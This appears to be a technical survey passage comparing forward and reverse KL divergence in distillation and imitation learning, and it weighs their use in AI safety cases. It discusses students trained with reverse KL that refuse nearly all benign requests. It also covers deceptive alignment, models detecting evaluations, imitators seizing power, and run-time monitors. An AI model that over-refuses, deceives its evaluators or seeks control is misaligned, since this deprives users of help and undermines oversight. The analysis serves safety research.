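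Models trained on human text provide a test of the forward KL relation. The teacher is the unknown source of the text, and the model's entropy should equal its log loss on the training data. Zucchet and Linderman found that the two matched closely at the end of pretraining in two families of models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. After further training on example conversations, OLMo 2's entropy matched its log loss on the conversations but no longer on the original text.

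A language model at such a minimum is therefore more varied than the human text it imitates. The size of the difference is unknown because the entropy of human text is unknown. Zucchet and Linderman also say that these models tend to give probability to text outside the human distribution. This is plausible, but it does not follow from the relation alone, because in the first row of the table the imitator's extra entropy comes entirely from actions that the human also takes.

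### Changing the divergence and the sampling separately

Because of the chain rule, switching the direction of KL over whole answers also switches it at each token and changes the text on which it is computed. Researchers can separate these two effects by fixing the source of text and then minimising either KL at every token.

Zucchet and Linderman trained a small student, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on mathematics problems with teachers of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used forward or reverse KL on answers from either the teacher or the student, which gave four combinations for each teacher and twelve runs in total.

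The choice of divergence had the largest effect on the student's entropy. Forward KL raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both sources of text. Training on the student's own answers also raised entropy, but this effect was two to three times smaller, and the size of the teacher hardly mattered. The low variety often seen after on-policy distillation therefore comes mainly from reverse KL at each token.

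The pattern is consistent, but it comes from only one run per combination. The researchers also dropped about a third of the teacher's answers because those answers reached no final result within 4,096 tokens, which favours problems the teacher solves concisely.

It is unclear from these runs whether forward or reverse KL gives better answers. During training, with answers sampled at temperature 1, reverse KL slightly improved the student's accuracy and forward KL reduced it. With less random sampling at the end of training, all twelve students scored between 43.0% and 46.3%, compared with 42.9% for the untrained student. Part of forward KL's apparent disadvantage may therefore come from sampling too randomly from a more varied model. Zucchet and Linderman did not tune the settings for accuracy and warn against reading the scores as a ranking.

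Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) had earlier tested the same four combinations in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* and examined accuracy more closely. They trained on either the first 128 tokens of each answer or up to 4,096. The table shows results on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, for students trained on their own answers with the 4-billion-parameter teacher. In evaluation, they cut answers off at 8,192 tokens.

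| Training length | Divergence | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in three attempts | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | Forward KL | 34.3% | 55.6% | 3,876 |
| 128 tokens | Reverse KL | 42.7% | 55.3% | 2,482 |
| 4,096 tokens | Forward KL | 46.4% | 60.7% | 2,031 |
| 4,096 tokens | Reverse KL | 47.4% | 60.0% | 8,189 |

With one attempt per problem, reverse KL was 2.45 percentage points more accurate than forward KL, averaged over four benchmarks, both teachers and both sources of text. With several attempts, reverse KL had no advantage after short training, and forward KL was 1.4 points ahead after long training. One would expect this pattern if reverse KL concentrates the student on fewer solutions. However, two of the benchmarks are small competition sets, where one or two problems can change a score by several points.

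Long training on reverse KL also drove entropy close to zero, and nearly every answer ran to the length limit. This hurt later reinforcement learning. A student trained on reverse KL started out more accurate on MATH500 than its forward KL counterpart, but its accuracy fell from about 45% to 36%, while the counterpart's rose from about 40% to 45%.

Zhao and colleagues agree with Zucchet and Linderman that the source of text affects entropy much less than the direction of KL does. The two studies used the same student model and most of the same settings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two studies would normally be.

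Reverse KL is especially risky in self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given extra information, such as a correct solution. The extra information makes the teacher's outputs less varied, and when the teacher is next updated from the student, it also loses any variety the student has lost. In Zucchet and Linderman's experiment on chemistry questions, entropy collapsed under reverse KL but stayed stable under an equal mix of forward and reverse KL.

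The choice of score can also determine which divergence looks better. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained a student of 546 million parameters on a teacher of 1.82 billion. The student's log loss on text was 2.42 after training on forward KL and 2.70 after reverse KL, so the reverse KL student gave the actual next token about 24% less probability, as a geometric average. The paper recommends forward KL, partly because it takes less computation. But forward KL training targets log loss, so the test favours it by construction. Scoring both students on reverse KL would bias the comparison the other way.

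### Which mistakes each direction corrects

Training changes a model through its logits. If p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's, gradient descent pushes the logit of token x by an amount proportional to:

- Forward KL: p(x) − q(x)
- Reverse KL: q(x) × ( log( p(x)/q(x) ) + KL(q||p) )

*ReTaCo* (2026), a paper on controlling distillation targets, points out that the reverse KL push vanishes as the student's probability for a token approaches zero. The forward KL push does not. For the assistant's two typical faults, the pushes are these:

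| Student's fault | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for help 0.1% of the time instead of 30% | +0.299 | +0.006 |
| Invents a source 5% of the time instead of once in a million | −0.050 | −0.516 |

The gradient that restores the missing habit is about 50 times larger under forward KL, while the gradient that removes the invented sources is about ten times larger under reverse KL. Optimisers rescale their updates, so training times will not necessarily differ by the same ratios.

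When the student and teacher nearly agree on every token, forward and reverse KL have almost equal gradients. Zucchet and Linderman stress that a small average KL does not guarantee this, because the average can be small even when there are large relative differences on rare tokens. The two gradients differ most on those tokens.

Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, tested how well a student model learns something new under each direction of KL. They wrote 480 short programs that stopped just before the name of a recently released library function. The student predated the functions, but the teacher had learned them. On functions whose names the student initially considered very unlikely, training with forward KL quickly raised the student's rate of correct names to the teacher's. Reverse KL and JS were much slower. An equal mixture of forward and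 reverse KL worked about as well as forward KL alone, because it keeps half of the forward KL gradient.

They also prove that forward KL needs a number of steps on the order of log(1/q₀) to raise a token from a small starting probability q₀. For reverse KL, the number is at least of order

q₀^(−1/(1 + log(V − 1))) / log(1/q₀)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With two tokens and q₀ at one in a million, this expression is about 72,000, against 14 for forward KL. With 50,000 tokens, it is only 0.2, so the theorem says little about real language models. The experiment with library functions is the better evidence.

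Strauss and colleagues found that reverse KL matched or outperformed forward KL in mathematics, where the students solved 13% or 23% of problems before training. Its advantage grew as the teacher grew from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Reverse KL mostly raised the probability of tokens that were already likely under the student, whereas forward KL often raised the probability of unlikely ones, which may have led the student to start reasoning that it could not complete.

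Mixing forward and reverse KL can keep some of the benefits of both, as it did in the noisy-teacher experiments. In Zhao and colleagues' long training runs, a mixture with most of its weight on forward KL preserved most of reverse KL's accuracy, sometimes slightly exceeding it, and kept entropy and answer length stable. With equal weights, answers still became too long. They tested the mixtures with only one teacher, on the student's own answers.

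*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) varies the mixture from token to token. It uses reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL only at positions where the teacher's entropy exceeds a threshold. This is meant to preserve the teacher's variety there without forcing the student to cover every unlikely token elsewhere.

This rule could miss rare precautions. A teacher that asks for help 30% of the time and otherwise answers directly has an entropy of 0.611. If it asks 1% of the time, its entropy is 0.056. With any threshold between these values, the rule uses reverse KL in the second case, and reverse KL does little to restore the habit of asking once the student has nearly lost it.

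### Refusals and harmful answers

Accuracy and entropy do not show whether a student does things its teacher would not. The human assistant asks for help 30% of the time and answers directly 70% of the time, and an imitator that reversed these frequencies would have the same entropy. Two studies from 2026 measured refusals or successful attacks under more than one divergence.

Strauss and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 6,000 requests, half harmful and half benign. The 8-billion-parameter teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. Training on reverse KL over whole answers made the student refuse nearly all the benign requests. When training compared the models token by token, forward KL, reverse KL and JS all moved the student's refusal rates towards the teacher's. Excessive refusal also appeared with a different pair of models.

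The chain rule explains the difference. Let v be the student's first choice, to refuse or to answer, and let K(v) be the reverse KL of the rest of the response after that choice. Then

KL(Q||P) = KL(q||p) + Σ q(v) K(v)

and for given values of K, the best q(v) is proportional to p(v) e^(−K(v)). Refusals are short and formulaic, so student and teacher soon agree on how to continue them. Helpful answers leave more room for disagreement. If K is 1 after a refusal and 10 after an answer, the best student refuses 99.9% of benign requests, although the teacher refuses 17.5%. Training on single tokens ignores K when it adjusts the first choice.

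If the student can eventually copy the teacher's answers, K falls to zero and the bias disappears. When the student is too small to copy them, refusing too often can remain the true minimum of reverse KL. A low reverse KL over whole trajectories keeps the student close to things the teacher might do, but here the student could achieve it by refusing so often that it is almost useless.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) transferred safe behaviour from languages with plenty of training data to languages with little. The table shows how often attacks still succeeded on two test sets.

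| Model and test | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, MultiJail | 12.79% | 10.04% | 10.85% |
| Qwen-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 9.53% | 7.62% | 8.02% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, MultiJail | 2.67% | 2.03% | 2.38% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.84% | 1.78% | 2.62% |

Reverse KL had the lowest attack success rate in all four cases, a fifth to a half lower than forward KL's. This does not support a general claim that reverse KL is safer, because the comparison counts only successful attacks, and a model that also refused more harmless requests could look better than it is.

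The measured rates are also far higher than those that matter for the worst accidents. To show with 95% confidence that a model gives a certain harmful answer less than once in a million times, a tester would need about three million independent answers without a case. The teachers in both studies were language models that could supply their own probabilities. With a human demonstrator, reverse KL training would have to estimate the probabilities with a classifier, as AIRL does. None of these language-model experiments tested whether reverse KL has the same effects when the probabilities are estimated this way.

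## Which divergence a safety case should rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The natural argument for an imitator is that its human demonstrators do the job acceptably and it acts as they do, so it will do the job acceptably too. *TAIL-Safe* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots that learned by imitation, observes that the field has traditionally measured success at the task and calls safety after deployment a nascent area. The field has therefore not yet settled what "acts as they do" should mean in such an argument. There are arguments for each of reverse KL, squared Hellinger distance and total variation, and some researchers argue from human-likeness without naming a divergence.

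### Reverse KL: ruling out what no human would do

The case for reverse KL is that the worst outcomes come from actions no human would take, and that reverse KL penalises those actions most.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) give a precise reason for the second premise. If an outcome is impossible under a trusted policy, it is also impossible under any policy with a finite KL divergence from the trusted one. A limit on total variation does not guarantee this. They use KL(proposed policy || trusted policy), which is reverse KL when the trusted policy is the human's. Forward KL does not give the same guarantee, since Imitator 1 invents sources and still has a forward KL of only 0.051.

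This protection is absolute only for events with exactly zero probability under human behaviour. For rare events, it is only logarithmic. The first premise also needs support. *DexDICE* (2026), a method that learns from two kinds of expert, proves that an ideal version of its policy never leaves the region its safe demonstrations cover. It adds that this means safety in the world only if the demonstrated behaviour is safe. Otherwise, the theorem shows only that the policy agrees with the demonstrations.

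People do cause harm, and an imitator deployed at scale can repeat that harm many times. Suppose human support agents tell a customer a harmful lie in one conversation out of 10,000. A perfect imitator has a reverse KL of zero, but in ten million conversations a day it tells about 1,000 such lies. No divergence can detect them, because it only measures how the imitator differs from the human, so the safety case needs separate evidence about the people in the recordings.

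A further difficulty is that nobody knows a person's probabilities. A developer could train a model P̂ of the human and measure the imitator's reverse KL from that model instead. It follows from the definitions that

KL(Q||P) = KL(Q||P̂) + Σ Q(x) log( P̂(x) / P(x) )

The last sum is large if the model overestimates how likely a person is to do something that the imitator does, and infinite if a person would never do it. Log-loss training makes P̂ accurate on average over what people do, but this sum is an average over what the imitator does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues warn that a KL constraint to a learned Bayesian imitation of a trusted policy may fail to restrain a capable reward-maximising agent. Their reason is that, in new situations, the imitation gives non-negligible probability to simple actions that the trusted policy would never take.

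The same formula points to a remedy. If P̂(x) never exceeds P(x), the last sum cannot be positive, so the divergence from the model is an upper limit on the divergence from the human. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose to get such an underestimate from the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed, which uses the lowest probability among its plausible models. Suppose two models of the human assistant are still plausible:

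| | Answers directly | Asks for help | Invents a source | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0 |
| Average of the two | 72.5% | 25% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Lowest of the two | 70% | 20% | 0 | 10% |

The average across the plausible models still allows invented sources. The lowest values exclude them because one of those models rules them out. The system hands the remaining 10% of questions to the human. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the lowest value never exceeds the human's real probability.

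This is the best available answer to the problem of unknown probabilities, but nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator for a large network. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but hesitate to endorse this where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers all the important possibilities. The imitator may also need a person available for a long time, because the theorem guarantees only that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. A probability of t^(−0.4) at step t would satisfy this, and it is still 0.4% after a million steps. The limit that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove on the imitator's reverse KL also grows as t^(2/3), so it is a hundred times higher for a run a thousand times longer.

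Reverse KL can also be small when an imitator drops a precaution, as with Imitator 2, which never asked for help. The formulas imply that its size depends heavily on what the recordings contain. Suppose a nurse double-checks one dose in a hundred, always because the dose looks wrong. If the recorded situation includes the dose, she never gives a wrong-looking dose without checking it, and an imitator that does has an infinite reverse KL. If the recording leaves out the dose, she seems to check 1% of doses at random, and an imitator that never checks has a reverse KL of only 0.01. The same applies to refusing a request or stopping a task. A safety case built on reverse KL therefore has to show that the system receives the cues that make people refuse, stop or ask for help.

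### Log loss: a guarantee from recordings

Log-loss training needs only recordings of the demonstrator, and its guarantee in squared Hellinger distance limits both actions a human would not take and omissions of human behaviour. It is the most practical starting point when the demonstrator is a person, because a developer can collect the required evidence.

The guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, whose own theorems need the same assumption, call it infeasible in many contexts because a computational model of a person will always differ from the person. They find it plausible that an imitator would cause few bad events if the best approximation in its class causes few, but they leave the proof to others. This can be false for log loss, because when the class lacks the demonstrator's policy, minimizing log loss may select a model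 that makes far more errors than the best one in the class.

Even with a suitable class, the theorem bounds an average over the situations in the training data. If a type of starting situation s makes up a share r of the recordings, the definition of squared Hellinger distance gives

h² within situation s ≤ (overall h²) / r

With a million trajectories and the policy class from the earlier example, the overall limit was 0.000049. The table applies the formula to situations that occur at different frequencies.

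| Share of training situations | Highest chance of an action no human would take there |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 43% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 100% |

The last row describes a situation with about twenty recordings. A network may well learn from twenty examples how people respond to a fire alarm, but the theorem does not guarantee it. This matters because emergencies are rare in ordinary recordings and users may bring a system problems that its demonstrators rarely met. For a situation with no recordings, the theorem gives no limit.

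One response is to check at run time whether the system is still in situations similar to those in its training data. *TAIL-Safe* learns a score for each state and action pair that estimates whether the policy can still complete its task from there. It keeps the score from changing abruptly so that estimates between observed safe and unsafe states are more reliable. Experiments with a robot arm on two real tasks showed that it could monitor the policy at run time. Such a monitor covers cases that the theorem does not, but it too has to generalise from limited data.

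### Total variation: one tolerance for every event

Total variation sets one tolerance for all events, including those that nobody thought to list, and for every reward with a known maximum. This is what a safety case needs for frequent and minor harms. If people are rude to 2% of customers and the total variation is 0.001, the system is rude to at most 2.1%.

The same tolerance is too loose for disasters, as the earlier example of a model maximising an imperfect reward showed. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that, under a limit on total variation from the trusted policy, such a model raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for that reward.

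Cohen, Hutter and Nanda object more generally to guarantees that assume a fixed maximum loss. They write that if a demonstrator never lets something happen, there might be an arbitrarily good reason for that. Assuming a fixed maximum rules out this possibility.

Engineers often measure rare disasters by conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. If costs lie between 0 and C, the definitions imply that a total variation of ε can change this average by up to Cε/α. With ε = 0.01 and α = 1%, the possible change is C, the full range of costs, so the limit on total variation does not constrain the average cost of the worst 1% of outcomes. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) adds a constraint on this tail average to its imitation loss, on the grounds that the original loss does not explicitly include safety requirements, even if the expert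 respected them while recording. Someone then has to specify which outcomes are costly. Imitation is attractive partly because it avoids that step, but the step seems worth taking for a few known disasters.

### Is a good imitator safe because people are?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation on both counts. This outcome would be very surprising, since an advanced imitator will probably imitate well.

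Cohen and Hutter describe the target of training as indistinguishability from humans. They do not tie this to a divergence, but the choice matters. Suppose an imitator copies people exactly, except that it tries to seize power in one trajectory out of a million, which no human would do. Its total variation, squared Hellinger distance and forward KL are all about one in a million, while its reverse KL is infinite. The best possible judge, shown one trajectory, would identify its source correctly only 50.00005% of the time, yet the imitator would try to seize power about a thousand times in a billion trajectories.

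"Good" imitation would therefore have to mean either that the reverse KL from humans is finite, which no one can check from recordings, or that another divergence is much smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of trajectories the system will ever run. Current theorems do not establish either for a large network.

However, the argument is also supported by the fact that seizing control would take a long series of coordinated unhuman actions, while ordinary errors are scattered. Suppose an attempt needs twenty such actions. If each has an independent chance of 0.1%, the probability that all twenty occur is 10^(−60). If instead a mechanism inside the network triggers either all twenty or none, and triggers them in 0.1% of trajectories, that probability is 0.1%. Yet total variation is 0.02 for the scattered errors and only 0.001 for the coordinated ones. Squared Hellinger distance and forward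 KL are also larger for the scattered errors, and reverse KL is infinite for both. None of the four measures is larger for the coordinated errors, even though those are more dangerous.

A safety case based on human-likeness thus needs an argument about how errors arise, and most of Cohen and Hutter's paper is one. They reply to six stories in which an imitator causes extinction. Most of the stories involve a subroutine that takes over the system's behaviour. In one, a system that can simulate human planning must contain a planner, which then acts on its own plans. Cohen and Hutter answer that producing a plan inside a simulation does not carry it out. The planner chooses among the simulated person's possible actions, and nothing connects its choice to real-world actions of its own.

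The story most relevant to divergences is deceptive alignment. Here a subroutine with its own aims imitates people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and then acts differently after deployment. All four measures could be zero in every training situation. Cohen and Hutter give two replies:

- The subroutine would need to believe that it lives in a world that continues after the next training update. Predicting human actions does not require this belief, so training has no reason to produce it.
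- During training, its only useful task would be to approve the output of the part that computes human behaviour. A constant "yes" would do this equally well, so training should gradually replace the subroutine.

They concede that the second reply is not conclusive and depends on the network's architecture. LawZero's *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* reports that AI systems have begun to detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Developers usually train such systems with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so this is only weak evidence against the safety of pure imitators. It is better evidence that a safety case for the imitation stage does not carry over to later training. Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planning agents trained for competence far more dangerous, and recommend that regulators treat them separately.

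### No data on people with unprecedented power

Vasco Grilo shared a draft of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024. In the discussion there, a critic whom Grilo addresses as Matthew objected that no human has been able to take control of humanity, so the fact that none has done so does not show that none would want to. He wrote that there is "zero data" on what people would do if they suddenly had such power.

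The objection applies to every divergence. If no demonstrator has ever been in a situation, the recordings don't show how likely people are to take each action there. An imitator could have zero divergence on all four measures in ordinary situations and still behave in any way once it had exceptional power. Even a perfect copy might not be safe. If one person in a thousand would abuse such power, and each of 1,000 copies imitated a randomly chosen person, there would be a 63% chance that at least one copy would abuse it. The LawZero paper likewise warns that human-like drives could be dangerous when combined with superhuman capabilities.

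Grilo replied that people's interest in further wealth and power declines as they gain more, that they usually acquire power gradually, and that many imitators would keep one another in check. The critic doubted the first point. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance to get away with it. He still agreed with the paper's main conclusion. He thinks imitators are probably safe because they will lack such power, but he considers weakness a poor long-term basis for safety.

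His objection is stronger against the claim that an imitator would not seize control than against the claim that an imitator in control would not accept human extinction. He is fairly confident that the vast majority of people would not want humanity to die out, although he calls this an extrapolation. A safety case could address the objection by requiring limits on any imitator's power, so that it stays in situations for which recordings exist.

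*Just Imitate Humans?* (Cohen, 2019) proposed recording how a group of people in a house respond at a keyboard to whatever appears on a screen. A learner would find the most probable policy given the recordings and then freeze it. Many fast copies of that policy might together be capable enough to prevent others from building dangerous AI. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, worried that the learner might adopt superhuman planning because it explained the data more simply than human planning did. Cohen replied that the recordings would quickly rule this out, because a superhuman planner would already have behaved differently at the keyboard.

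This reply is convincing for a learner that weighs every hypothesis against all the data. But Krueger had in mind a neural network, which might learn planning in general before it learns the limits of human planning. Training could then include a dangerous period, even if the finished imitator was accurate.

### When exact imitation is out of reach

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, accepts that an exact imitation of a person would be as well aligned as that person. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he asks how fast this assurance disappears as the copy becomes less exact, and says that it depends on the "distance metric". He considers several kinds of imperfect copy:

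| How the copy differs | Yudkowsky's assessment |
|---|---|
| Small numerical differences in its output | The assurance disappears quickly against clever manipulation |
| Same person, but five IQ points less intelligent | A fairly good assurance remains |
| No human can tell it from a person | No assurance about anything humans cannot detect |

His example of an undetectable harm is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also manipulates the computer's memory to send out phone signals. A person who inspects the program might never notice.

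Unlike every kind of closeness in this table, the four divergences compare probabilities, so it does not matter how small a change in the program is or whether anyone can see it. If people never write programs with hidden signals, the share of the imitator's programs that contain one is at most h². This is an inference from the formulas. It gives a theorem that bounds h² an advantage over testing, because the bound covers harms that nobody knows how to look for.

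The difficulty is the amount of data, and Yudkowsky's estimate closely matches the log-loss theorem. He imagines a million candidate predictors, some of which give corrupted outputs a total probability of one in a million. This leaves those predictors less probability for real human outputs, so each human sample lowers their odds by one part in a million. A million samples lower them by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Outweighing a million candidates takes about ln(1,000,000) × 1,000,000, or 14 million samples. In his scenario each sample is a person thinking for a day, so this is roughly 38,000 years of human thought. He suspects the true number may be higher.

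Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher whose plan Yudkowsky was criticising, replied that far fewer samples should be enough. He agreed that perfect imitation is implausible but said that his plan does not depend on it. The plan aims for imitators that may "mess up all over the place" but do not pursue harmful goals. In effect, it depends on what kind of errors the imitators make rather than on the total probability of error. Christiano expects to need other methods, such as close oversight by a more capable system, to control the kind of error.

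Christiano's earlier essay on Arbital, *Against mimicry*, explains why he distrusts closeness to a human as a goal. A copycat is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", but if a machine can't match a person, the closest copy can be useless. Suppose a human stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and drops them 5% of the time. A robot can drop them just as the human does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them, and the human never takes that long. Christiano writes that, under many definitions of the best imitation, including KL divergence, the robot should fail every time.

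Applying the formulas to his example gives a more varied result:

| Measure | Always drops the blocks | Stacks slowly 95% of the time, drops them 5% | Always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Reverse KL | 3.00 | infinite | infinite |
| Squared Hellinger | 1.55 | 1.90 | 2 |
| Total variation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

As stated, the claim about KL holds only for reverse KL, because forward KL is infinite whatever the robot does. But if the robot has some small, fixed chance of stacking the blocks quickly, forward KL is finite and, like reverse KL, is lowest when the robot fails the rest of the time. Total variation is the same for a robot that always fails and one that fails only as often as the human. None of the measures favours the slow, reliable robot that the user wants.

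Cohen answered in 2019 that the imitator should minimise forward KL, the KL divergence from the human policy to its own. It would then learn everything a human can do that it is capable of learning. He dismissed the rest of the complaint as a wish for a system that is both safe and better than an imitator. This does little to answer the case of a robot that cannot stack quickly, because forward KL does not favour the slow robot either. Failure is harmless in this example, but if the demonstrator's rare failures were dangerous, the closest available imitator could be one that always produces them.

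In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes changing what the human does. The human must still complete the task, but tries to make the result look like the machine's work. The machine is trained to look like the human, and an evaluator tries to tell them apart. In the example, the human would stack the blocks slowly so that the robot could copy the demonstration. This brings the problem closer to realizable, whichever divergence training minimises.

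Christiano argues that an evaluator able to recognise catastrophic actions would also discourage them, because a person would be very unlikely to take them. But the formulas suggest that the scheme, like total variation, does little to discourage very rare catastrophes, because the evaluator gains or loses one point per guess whether the action that revealed the machine was clumsy or catastrophic. The scheme also works only for tasks that the human and the machine can complete in the same way. Christiano notes that if a person can only walk and a machine can only crawl, both can move, but not in the same way.
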